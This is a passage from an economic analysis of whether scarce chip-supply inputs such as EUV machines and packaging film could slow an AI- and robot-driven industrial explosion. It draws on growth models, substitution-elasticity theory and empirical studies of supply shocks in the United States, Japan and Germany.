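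The other calculation starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI control, might be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that built it, which the factory's owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles in one year, new factories have to pay for themselves about ten times faster. Building a factory in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper cognitive labour lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the other.

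The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the capital ratio, and they also use BEA data. The robot calculation is more independent, but it first gave five months and reached a year only after rough corrections. Their appendix also ends with a looser estimate, "on the order of a few years", partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

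### How waiting time slows growth

The equation given earlier for a recurring wait has a short derivation. Suppose each unit of capital produces k units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work T years after the economy has committed the resources. The capital that enters service today then depends on how much capital existed T years ago:

dK/dt = k · K(t − T),

where K(t) is now the capital stock at time t. If the stock grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller T years ago by a factor of exp(−gT). Therefore

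g = k · exp(−gT).

The unknown g appears on both sides because the faster the industry grows, the more a delay holds it back. The equation can be solved by repeated substitution. For k = 1 and T = 1, a first guess of 1 gives 0.37, then 0.69, 0.50 and 0.61, and the values converge on 0.57.

| Wait T (years) | g if k = 1 | Doubling time (years) | g if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
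| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.63 | 0.60 |

The last column shows that if capital becomes twice as productive, the growth rate doubles when there is no wait but rises by only about 40 per cent when there is a two-year wait. The more productive the machines become, the more the growth rate depends on how long it takes to put them to work.

T is usually shorter than the construction time. Builders add materials gradually, so in a factory that takes a year to build, the average beam or pump is in place for about six months before the factory opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish typical structures in three to six months.

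In the full model, each good has its own lead time, and a lead time of T years multiplies the amount of that good the economy must have on order or in service by exp(gT). At a growth rate g of 0.59, a two-year lead time multiplies that amount by 3.3. This is a large burden for buildings, which make up about half of all capital. For data centres, at 0.5 per cent of output, the same factor would raise the share to less than 2 per cent. Binder's view that a chip industry with long lead times can simply be larger depends on this calculation. It works if chipmakers and their suppliers can expand ahead of demand.

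### From today's economy to the fast one

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but in Part 2 Binder starts from the actual US economy. He groups the input-output tables into 71 sectors and lets an imaginary planner decide how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to invest, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. He measures progress mainly by the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy and energy is the slowest of the important sectors to expand.

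At emergency utilisation and with no construction delays, energy output doubles after 2.4 years, again 1.4 years later, and a third time 1.1 years after that. Machinery and metals output doubles within months because today's economy makes so little of them relative to what growth requires. Delays and consumption slow growth. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent savings, the first takes 6.7 years. Binder concludes that the first doubling takes roughly four to five years under most plausible assumptions.

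A simpler model in the same part shows why a small start matters so little. Investors put a share of national output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1 per cent, because a sector that starts 130 times smaller needs only about seven more doublings to catch up. The same reasoning would apply to a tiny supplier of film or glass cloth if its output could also double every year or so.

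Binder's model also gives a rough estimate of how many chips the changeover would need. Its robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. If each robot runs all the time and needs 1 PFLOP/s, together they would need about 670,000 eight-GPU servers, or a little over 5 million GPUs. With a hundred times the computing per robot, they would need more than 500 million GPUs. Neither figure includes the GPUs for the AI that replaces office workers and engineers.

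Part 2 assumes that AI and robots can already do every job and that investors act at once. In practice, early automated construction would be slower while its builders were still learning, but companies would probably have shifted towards automation before AI and robots could do every job. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks they provide very little evidence of how likely one is. That is a fair description of a planner's optimum, which gives the fastest feasible route, because real investors may take a different one.

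### Changing the recipes

Parts 1 and 2 keep the production methods of 2017, which suited expensive workers and low interest rates. In Part 3, Binder changes the methods but allows only techniques that exist or have existed. He starts by giving each industry its own waiting times, shortened to what he thinks AI could achieve. This yields a growth rate of 0.68 a year before accounting for depletion.

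He is most confident about removing whatever exists only for human workers. Firms without people need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and dropping these raises the rate to 0.88 a year. Three further changes are less certain. AI could bring average plants closer to the best ones. It could replace durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment if the economy will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out. And with labour so cheap, each industry could use more robots and less specialised machinery. Together, the four changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

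Binder also lets the model choose among the recipes of five years, going back to 1947, for 97 goods that are similar enough to compare. American industry used more labour and less capital per unit of output in 1947 than in 2017, so its old methods would suit an economy with almost free labour. Adding this option to the first three changes raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. His central range for Part 3 is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

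The upper half of that range has little evidence behind it. The estimates of how far engineers could lighten each type of equipment came from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and Binder says no empirical figures support them. The historical recipes also don't directly help with making chips, because no earlier economy could make modern robots or processors. In this calculation, the 2017 economy supplies both.

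### Payback times and the limits of energy

A sector's *payback time* is how long its new capital must run to produce as much of the sector's own product as was used to build and maintain that capital, including what its suppliers used. For a power station, this is the time it takes to generate as much electricity as was used to build and maintain it, including the electricity used to make its steel and machinery. The payback times are the diagonal entries of matrix K, and Part 4 lists them for today's technology and for an economy that runs on present-day solar power.

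| Sector | Payback, current technology (years) | Payback, solar economy (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Compute | 0.028 | 0.028 |

An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time of any of its sectors. Electricity therefore limits the solar economy's growth to 0.64 a year, and its von Neumann rate is 0.48. Compute has a payback time of about ten days, which would by itself allow growth of almost 36 a year, so by this measure it does not look like a bottleneck.

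This is weak reassurance, though, because the payback time of compute measures only the small amount of computing that goes into making more computers. It does not account for how long a fab takes to build or whether anyone can supply its lithography machines. Payback times also give only upper limits on growth. In the steel-and-machines economy, both industries have a payback time of 0.625 years, so each alone would allow growth of 1.6 a year, twice the 0.8 that the economy can reach.

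Most of Part 4 concerns how fast energy production could grow with much better engineering. Binder designs a solar power system to last one year instead of 25, with panels like thin plastic sheeting and batteries that run on iron ore. When he includes the factories that make the system, he finds its output could double in between ten days and a month, even with transport delays of up to twelve days at every step. The design depends on technologies that nobody has yet used at scale, and he worked it out with the help of AI.

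For each process, Binder estimates how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. This takes 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell, 151 days for a fab making the simple silicon switches in the system's power converters, and 235 days for the present-day semiconductor industry. By this measure, chipmaking ties up far more capital than smelting, even for devices much simpler than an AI processor.

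Binder does not claim that the rest of the economy could keep up with such a system. He expects mining and smelting to be manageable, but vehicles, robots and silicon chips have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. He writes that it "seems plausible that these could be more constraining" and that they are harder to reason about from first principles than energy is. The fastest growth rates in the series are therefore limits on energy production, and he offers no comparable estimate for chips.

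### Build times without order queues

The treatment of time in Part 3 matters most for chokepoints. Binder counts how long it takes to make a thing but not how long a buyer waits for its turn. The model uses three months for a large transformer, the time a factory spends making it, although customers may wait years for delivery. This is reasonable if every industry grows at the same rate, because orders then never outrun capacity and no queue forms. But if one supplier can grow by only 20 per cent a year while its customers double, its queue gets longer every year, and the model omits that growing delay. Chip suppliers' order queues, documented in the production records of the AI boom, are the evidence of how far the real industry departs from equal growth.

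Binder sets the production cycle for an advanced chip at 90 days, based on figures for TSMC and Intel. He then assumes that AI shortens most production cycles to a third, so a wafer would take about 30 days to pass through the fab. He shortens the time needed to bring a new fab into full operation by a similar factor and removes all regulatory delay. He recognises that some steps have physical minimums, including the slow improvement of a fab's yield. He gives AI data centres no waiting time beyond that of their parts.

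The threefold reduction is an assumption about what robots and good management could do, guided by the fastest examples on record. Fabs are already highly automated, so it is not obvious that more labour would speed them up that much. The Samsung engineer in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* expects that if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, total chip output would grow by only 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent without them, though that forecast covers only the next two or three years.

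The data also obscure chipmaking in other ways. The BEA reports capital stocks for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives fabs the average capital needs of the whole computer and electronics industry. Judging whether such averages hide a sole supplier takes economic theory as well as data. The tables also date from 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines in mass production. Binder also rules out new trade. In Part 1 the economy is closed, and in Part 2 imports and exports stay at their present balance while all additional production comes from domestic capacity. The US would therefore have to make its own lithography machines, and in the model it can do so with the usual mix of inputs for a US machinery sector.

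## Economic theory of small inputs that cannot be replaced

In a comment on Part 1 of his series, Binder (djbinder) argued that semiconductor production is "just not that large a fraction of the physical capital required", even if chips turn out to be expensive. A reader who expected leading-edge chips to be the main limit was not persuaded. The reader thought the outcome depends entirely on whether a huge increase in spending can make up for long lead times in a very complex industry, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than the first. That timing is plausible, since AI firms could double their use of advanced processor dies about three times just by outbidding other buyers.

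Another reader asked whether the worry was about leading-edge chips or all chips, since EUV lithography might be hard to scale up quickly while production of older chips could grow fast. Binder thought it would be easy to check whether his use of larger sectors obscured a limit, and added this to his to-do list. Economists have studied for decades the underlying question of how much damage the loss of a cheap input can do.

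### When cost share is the right measure

A firm that can buy as much of an input as it likes keeps buying until one more unit adds no more to output than it costs. If the input's price is p, the last unit therefore adds p dollars of output:

ΔY/Δx = p,

where Y is the value of output and x is the quantity of the input. Multiplying both sides by x/Y gives

(ΔY/Y) / (Δx/x) = px/Y.

The percentage change in output equals the percentage change in the input multiplied by the input's share of costs. If the input accounts for 1 per cent of costs, losing 1 per cent of it lowers output by 0.01 per cent.

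Charles Hulten proved a version of this for a whole economy in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978). *Hulten's theorem* is that a small productivity change in one industry changes national output in proportion to that industry's sales divided by GDP. The number of other industries that depend on the product has no additional effect, because their need for it already affects its price and therefore its sales.

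The theorem assumes an efficient economy, which may not hold at chokepoints. A supplier may keep its price steady and make customers wait. Those customers would pay more than they do, so their spending understates what even a small loss of supply would cost them.

The theorem's restriction to small changes matters more. The next table shows how much output an economy loses when it loses part of an input with a 1 per cent cost share. Each column assumes a different elasticity of substitution, σ, between that input and everything else. The column for Hulten's rule holds the cost share at 1 per cent, which is correct for losses of any size only if σ is exactly 1.

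| Part of the input lost | Hulten's rule | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 18% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 8% | 83% | 90% |

Hulten's rule works well for a 10 per cent loss of an input unless substitution is completely impossible. It can be wrong by a factor of more than thirty for a 90 per cent loss, which is what buyers of low-expansion glass cloth would face if Nittobo stopped production.

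David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) explain the difference in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls. Buyers therefore spend more on it in total, so its cost share rises and each further loss does more damage than the last. A better approximation is the percentage loss multiplied by the average of the cost shares before and after the shock.

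Baqaee and Farhi apply this to the oil shocks of the 1970s, when oil production fell about 13 per cent below its trend and oil's share of world output rose from about 1.8 to 7.6 per cent. Hulten's rule with the original share gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 per cent, gives 0.61 per cent. Even the larger estimate is modest, but a loss of 13 per cent is far smaller than the loss of a sole supplier, and the approximation fails when the loss is very large.

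Ajinomoto's packaging film shows how widely estimates of the loss from a supply cut can vary. The market for this type of film is worth about $514 million, and the AI chip market about $300 billion. Even if AI chips used all the film, it would make up less than 0.2 per cent of their value. By Hulten's rule, losing half the film would cost the AI chip market about $0.4 billion. If every package needs a fixed amount of film and there is none to spare, the loss would be $150 billion.

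The true figure would probably lie between these two because PC makers also use the film, and AI firms could outbid them for it. Baqaee and Farhi find that this kind of reallocation matters as much as the elasticity. But reallocation helps only while other buyers have film to give up, and AI's share of the total is growing.

### Weak links

One reason an input can be hard to replace is that a bad one spoils everything it goes into. Michael Kremer built a model around this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which he named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product needs n tasks, and each succeeds with some probability q. Expected output is proportional to

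q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Chipmaking fits this description well. If a chip needs 500 steps and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of chips work. If the success rate of one step drops to 90 per cent, only 55 per cent do. The fab then loses a tenth of its output, however little it spends on that step.

Kremer's model can also be used to quantify buyers' reluctance to switch to a cheaper material. Suppose a finished AI package is worth $30,000 and contains $10 worth of film. A rival film at half the price saves $5 per package, but if it makes one more package in a thousand fail, it costs an average of $30 per package. The model is about quality, however, and doesn't by itself imply a limit on growth. If the film stays equally good and its supply doubles along with everything else, output doubles too.

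In the model of Jones and Tonetti, output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, so slow-growing tasks keep output finite even if the others become unlimited. The limit depends heavily on σ. If an input with a 1 per cent cost share never grew while everything else became unlimited, output could rise a hundredfold with σ at 0.5, but only by two-thirds with σ at 0.1.

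Jones and Tonetti use 0.5 as their main value, partly because most estimates for labour and capital are near it. In their history of American business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Yet if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, there would have been almost no growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little while people still did the rest at their old pace.

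In their simulation, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. These figures come from an early draft and rest on automation rates that the two economists got by asking ChatGPT. The economists warn that the numbers will probably change.

The model's algebra applies to an industrial explosion, but its forecast does not, because an industrial explosion begins only once machines can do the human tasks that hold back growth in the simulation. In one version of the model, people perform a few tasks for ever, so labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent and growth falls towards the slow rate at which people improve. If the permanently slow input were a lithography machine instead, the machine's share of income would rise in the same way, and growth would fall towards the rate at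 which the machine improves.

Their data show that the share of American business income going to computers and other information technology fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computing and other inputs are poor substitutes, because the price of the abundant input then falls faster than its quantity grows. With the same elasticity, the chips' share would rise if factories and robots grew faster than the supply of chips. One declining share over about 25 years is weak evidence for a precise value of σ, but it suggests that σ is below one for computing.

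In *Bottlenecks*, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson (2023) look directly for lagging suppliers. They propose that an industry's progress depends on complementary advances by its suppliers. A carmaker cannot do much with better motors and software if batteries do not improve. If two industries' suppliers improve equally fast on average, the industry whose suppliers improve less evenly would therefore progress more slowly.

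They find this pattern in US data, where a wider spread in suppliers' productivity growth goes with slower productivity growth in the industry that buys from them. They estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if the spread had stayed at its 1977–1987 level. This is a statistical association, and something else could have both widened the spread and slowed growth. It also concerns productivity rather than missing deliveries. Still, it is evidence that the suppliers with the slowest productivity growth matter to an industry in a way that the average across its suppliers does not show.

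### A 1 per cent input that falls behind

A small cost share can quickly become large. Suppose that an input accounts for 1 per cent of costs and that its supply grows by 30 per cent a year, while everything else doubles every year. Both growth rates are illustrative.

Let x be the quantity of the scarce input and z the quantity of everything else, both set to 1 at the start. With a constant elasticity of substitution σ, the input's cost share s follows

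s/(1 − s) = (1/99) · (z/x)^k, where k = (1 − σ)/σ.

At the start z/x is 1, which gives s = 1 per cent. Each year z doubles and x grows by a factor of 1.3, so z/x grows by a factor of 2/1.3, or about 1.54. The share reaches one half when the left side equals 1, which means that (z/x)^k has reached 99. The number of years this takes is

t = ln 99 / (k · ln 1.54) = 10.7/k.

If σ is 0.5, then k is 1 and the answer is 10.7 years. If σ is 0.1, then k is 9 and the answer is about 1.2 years.

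| Year | Cost share, σ = 0.5 | Output compared with no shortage, σ = 0.5 | Cost share, σ = 0.1 | Output compared with no shortage, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 99% | 33% | 96% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99% | 96% | 70% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 97% | 99.9% | 46% |
| 5 | 8% | 93% | nearly 100% | 19% |
| 10 | 43% | 58% | nearly 100% | 2% |

With the higher elasticity, the shortage hardly matters for the first five doublings. After ten years, when the economy would otherwise have grown a thousandfold, it is only about nine and a half months behind. With the lower elasticity, it is more than two years behind by year five.

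When the scarce input's cost share reaches one half, growth has already slowed a good deal, although with σ at 0.1 output is only 7 per cent below its unrestricted path. The continuous growth rate of output at any time is the average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares. At a share of one half, the economy's doubling time has risen from one year to about 1.45 years, and it is rising towards the 2.6 years that the scarce input takes to double.

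The example is too optimistic because everything else keeps doubling whatever happens to output. In an industrial explosion, the new machines are part of that output, so once output slowed, the supply of machines would slow too.

Binder's fixed recipes correspond to an even harsher case, σ = 0. His reassuring result therefore holds even when nothing can replace chips, as long as the supply of every input keeps pace with the rest of the economy.

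### What sector averages hide

A table of industries can show how fast a scarce input's supply grows only if the input has its own row. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US tables that average EUV machines together with many other kinds of chipmaking machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that EUV machines make up a tenth of that category by value. If their output grows by 30 per cent in a year while output of all the other machines doubles, the category grows by 93 per cent. A model based only on the average would show fabs getting nearly all the equipment they needed, but a fab that needs EUV machines in a fixed ratio to etching tools could expand by only 30 per cent.

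Binder finds that averaging across products lowers his estimate of growth rather than raising it. His international comparison divides each economy into 45 sectors instead of 398. For the United States, the growth rate is 0.54 a year with 45 sectors and 0.61 with 398. A broad sector mixes products that need little capital with products that need a lot, so a model that cannot separate them assigns too much capital to the products that growth requires. Binder infers that finer tables would raise his estimates for other countries.

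That inference is sound for the kind of detail he tested, which is how much capital each product needs. But neither version limits how fast any supplier can expand, so comparing them cannot reveal the effect of such a limit.

Missing data make the description of chipmaking even vaguer. Where Binder has no breakdown of an industry's equipment, he assumes the industry uses the economy's average mix of investment goods. He models the robot industry as a mix of existing industries (40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment). These stand-ins are sensible for estimating the total amount of capital, but they are little help in determining whether a robot needs a particular chip.

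The tables show that chips also enter the economy outside data centres. Semiconductors make up about 49 per cent of the capital in Binder's data centres, but robots contain electronics too. The 0.5 per cent of output that he assigns to data centres is therefore not the full share of chips, although the tables do not show how much of the rest is leading-edge.

The model also has no foreign trade, so it represents EUV machines by the average mix of inputs that American producers use for that category of product. That mix doesn't include Zeiss's mirrors or the experience needed to make them, so an economy could have every input in it and still be unable to build an EUV machine.

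Giving EUV machines their own row in the table would be a useful correction, but it would lower the growth rate a lot only if the row also had a limit on how fast ASML and its suppliers could expand, whatever anyone paid them. A row with just an ordinary mix of inputs and a long lead time would hardly change the result. At Binder's main growth rate, even a three-year wait would raise a good's share of capital only from 0.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. National tables don't include the limit on expansion, so it has to come from studies of the firms.

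### How prices draw investment and redesign

The worked example assumes that supply of the scarce input grows at 30 per cent a year however valuable the input becomes, which is hard to believe given the price rises the example implies. With σ at 0.1, the input's price relative to that of output rises about 77-fold in 14 months. With σ at 0.5, it rises about 2,500-fold by the time the input's cost share reaches one half. Long before that, the supplier would be building every plant it could, rivals would be spending heavily to copy the product, and customers would be redesigning their products to use less of it. Much smaller incentives have already attracted entrants to the market for low-expansion glass cloth, where prices rose by only 20 to 30 per cent.

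A small cost share makes bad substitutes affordable. Suppose an economy could replace the 1 per cent input with something that did the same job at ten times the cost. The switch would cost roughly 9 per cent of output, which is painful but much better than losing most of it. The substitute would also stop a shortage from pushing the input's price above ten times its old level for long. For EUV machines, the obvious substitutes are several exposures on older DUV lithography machines, or larger and less efficient chips that don't need the finest patterns. But the supply of the substitute must also be able to expand quickly, and the most advanced DUV machines depend on Zeiss too.

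Jones and Tonetti represent redesign with a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but each task can have many procedures that are perfect substitutes. Tilling the soil, for example, is one task that farmers have done by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor. On this view, the essential task in a fab is to put a fine pattern on silicon, and using an EUV machine is one procedure for doing it. A sole supplier can hold back growth only until somebody develops another procedure that works well enough. The elasticity of substitution therefore rises with time. It may be close to zero in the month after a supplier fails, and much higher after engineers have had five years to change the design.

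The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for replacing an input that limits growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes cities and early industry as growing from 1600 to 1800 but held back by land, which supplied fuel as well as food. Around 1800, steam power let the economy replace the produce of land with coal, and growth took off. Rents stayed almost flat, whereas they would have soared if the economy had kept its old structure and land had become far scarcer. Land stopped constraining growth fairly quickly, but only after two centuries, which shows that demand for an alternative doesn't determine when one arrives. AI researchers could presumably search for alternatives much faster than eighteenth-century engineers, but they would still have to build and test what they found.

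Faster expansion by the existing supplier would help even without a substitute. The next table repeats the worked example with different growth rates for the scarce input, while everything else still doubles every year.

| Yearly growth of the scarce input | Years until its cost share is half, σ = 0.5 | Years until its cost share is half, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 18% | 8.7 | 1.0 |
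| 30% | 10.7 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 21 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 |

The top two rows roughly match the forecasts without and with capable AI in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. The improvement between them would make almost no difference. If AI and heavy investment could raise the figure to 90 per cent, even an input with very poor substitutes would take a decade to reach half of all costs, and yearly doubling over that decade would already be about a thousandfold expansion.

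The chip industry's place in this range depends on what holds it back now. Because skilled people are scarce, Negele and colleagues doubt that manufacturing capacity alone will bring the world's cumulative computing above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. If that shortage is the main limit, AI could move the industry well down the table. Abundant labour would help much less with the construction, process tuning and specialised parts that the Samsung engineer emphasises.

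## Statistical studies of supply shocks

The damage from an input shortage depends on how quickly firms find a way around it, which only measurement can determine. Economists look for *natural experiments*, events such as earthquakes or embargoes that cut some firms off from a supplier for reasons unrelated to how well those firms were doing. They then compare these firms with similar ones that kept their suppliers.

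### American disasters and specialised inputs

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed American companies through 41 natural disasters between 1978 and 2013, most of them hurricanes. Listed companies in the United States must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 per cent of their sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat used these disclosures to identify which of 2,051 customer firms had a supplier headquartered in a county hit by a disaster. They excluded pairs of firms based within 300 miles of each other, so that the same disaster would rarely hit both.

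After a disaster, the suppliers' sales growth fell by about 4 percentage points. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, from an average of about 10 per cent a year. The suppliers' deliveries made up only about 2.5 per cent of a customer's production costs, so the cost-share rule would predict a fall of about 0.1 points (2.5 per cent of 4) in the customer's growth. The measured fall is much closer to the full 4 points that would be expected if customers could not replace the input at all.

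Nearly all the damage came from suppliers of specialised inputs. Customers lost 4 to 5 percentage points of growth when the supplier belonged to an industry whose products mostly have no exchange or published reference price, and almost nothing when it made more standard goods. Barrot and Sauvagnat also used suppliers' research spending and patents to measure specialisation, and again found larger losses from specialised suppliers, though the difference was smaller.

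A firm that lacks one part also buys fewer of the others. Sales growth at the customers' other suppliers fell by 3.8 percentage points, although these suppliers were far from the disaster. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar lost by the suppliers hit by the disaster, but this figure partly double-counts the loss because the price of a finished product includes the price of its parts. Large inventories at the supplier delayed the fall in its customers' sales by about three months. Customers' sales did not later rise above their old path, so the orders seem to have been lost for good.

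These are losses to particular firms, and the economy may lose less if rivals take over the orders. In the median case the disaster hit only 8 per cent of sales in the supplier's industry, so most rivals still had their parts. Barrot and Sauvagnat also find lower output for whole industries, which suggests that rivals did not make up all of the loss. They are cautious about applying their results to larger shocks, because firms may prepare more carefully for those.

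### Japanese parts in American factories

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in north-east Japan stopped factories, ports and power stations. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, working paper 2015, journal article 2019) used monthly customs records to measure the effect on Japanese-owned factories in the United States. These factories got about 22 per cent of their inputs, by cost, from Japan. The comparison group was other multinationals in the United States, which got 1 per cent of their inputs from Japan and were weighted to match the Japanese-owned firms in size and industry.

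The Japanese-owned firms' imports of parts and materials fell by about half, and their output fell almost one for one with those imports. Monthly output figures did not exist for most of these firms, so Boehm and colleagues used the firms' exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. They checked this measure against the car industry, which publishes monthly production for each plant. Japanese carmakers' American output was almost 60 per cent below trend in May and back to about normal in September.

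Boehm and colleagues used these movements to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese materials and materials from elsewhere, and of 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's own labour and capital. At these values, a factory without its Japanese parts could do very little with its other parts, staff or machines. The sample contained only 105 Japanese-owned firms, and the uncertainty range around the 0.03 estimate extends up to 0.67.

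Firms without Japanese owners substituted between materials more easily, with elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6. One likely reason is that 86 per cent of the parts and materials that the Japanese-owned factories imported came from within their own corporate group, and a part that a parent company makes to its own design has few substitutes. Zeiss's optics for ASML are more like these parts than like goods sold on the open market.

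Boehm and colleagues stress that an elasticity applies only to a particular time horizon. The interruption was too short for firms to reorganise their suppliers, whereas a permanent loss would have given them the time and a reason to do so. Output recovered at about the same time as imports, so the quick recovery is mainly evidence of repairs in Japan, not evidence that American factories had learned to do without the parts.

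### The same earthquake inside Japan

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the shock through Japan's own supply network. A credit-reporting agency supplied data on about 750,000 firms, including the names of their suppliers and customers. About 21,000 firms had their headquarters in the disaster area. For every other firm, they counted the supply links between it and the nearest of these, and they used firms at least five links away as the comparison group. To keep direct damage out of the results, they dropped firms that were outside the disaster area but still in the four worst-hit prefectures.

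| Links from the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, customers' side (points) | Fall in sales growth, suppliers' side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Firms in western Japan show a similar pattern, which is evidence against power cuts as the explanation. The earthquake shut down many power stations, but the western grid runs at a different frequency from the eastern one and had no shortage. When the economists shuffled the supply links at random, the effect disappeared. The evidence is weaker in one respect, because a firm based elsewhere might own a plant in the disaster area. For firms with only one plant, the fall among direct customers was 2.3 points instead of 3.8.

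Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the network to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points. In the model, the figure would have been 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area had traded only with one another, so supply links to the rest of the country more than doubled the effect. Even so, the total is small for a disaster that destroyed, on their central estimate, about a third of the capital in the affected area. The four prefectures produced less than 5 per cent of Japan's output, and national industrial production was growing at its old rate again a year later.

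The same model gives an elasticity of substitution between inputs of 1.18 over a year, far above the 0.2 that Boehm and colleagues found over a few months. It also assumes that all inputs are equally easy to replace, though Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that real supply relationships differ in this respect.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a better test of losing a supplier for good than the Japanese case, because Japanese manufacturers could expect most of their suppliers to return. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that gas provided 27 per cent of Germany's primary energy in 2021, and that 55 per cent of that gas came from Russia.

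On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and seven other economists published a forecast that a complete cut-off of Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. They called this loss substantial but manageable. The forecast uses the same theory as Baqaee's work with Farhi on the 1970s oil shocks.

Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, rejected the forecast. According to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), he warned that entire branches of industry would have to shut down, and said it was irresponsible to calculate with mathematical models "that then don't really work". At the end of March, Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, asked whether Germany knowingly wanted "to destroy our entire economy".

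One side was thinking about individual plants and the other about the whole country. A chemical plant that uses gas as a raw material may have no substitute for it, but a country can buy gas from other suppliers, import the products that take the most gas to make, and let the users who value gas least give it up.

Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022. Moll and colleagues describe how households and firms adapted. Germany bought much more gas from other countries and used about a fifth less. GDP fell mildly, well within the forecast range. Households lost more than the fall in GDP suggests, because German workers' real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950.

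Moll and Schularick had helped write the forecast they were evaluating, but an outside economist reached the same verdict. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution by Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann*, concluded that events had confirmed the predictions, and that the shock may have been major for BASF but not for the economy as a whole. He added that good policy was essential, because the forecast assumed that high prices would still reach gas users and give them a reason to save. A supplier that keeps its price steady and makes customers queue removes much of that incentive.

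The forecast was also tested under easier conditions than it assumed, because Bachmann and colleagues had considered an immediate stop and Germany had several months to prepare. ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023) reports the reviewers' conclusion that the country could have withstood a stop in April 2022 as well. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a calculation, and there is no comparison group for a whole country.

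### Better substitutes with more time

Carvalho and colleagues compare their elasticity with two others, which suggest that substitution becomes easier with time. Peter and Ruane's study of Indian manufacturing has the longest horizon. It estimated an elasticity of 4.7 to 8 between broad categories of materials over seven years. The next table applies each estimate to an input that makes up 1 per cent of a manufacturer's spending on materials. The last two columns show the resulting fall in output if labour and capital adjust in proportion to materials.

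| Horizon | Elasticity between inputs | Output lost if 90% of the input disappears | Output lost if all of it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months, Japanese-owned firms | 0.2 | 68% | 100% |
| A few months, other multinationals | 0.62 | 5% | 100% |
| One year, Japan | 1.18 | 2% | 6% |
| Seven years, India | 4.7 to 8 | 1% | 1% |

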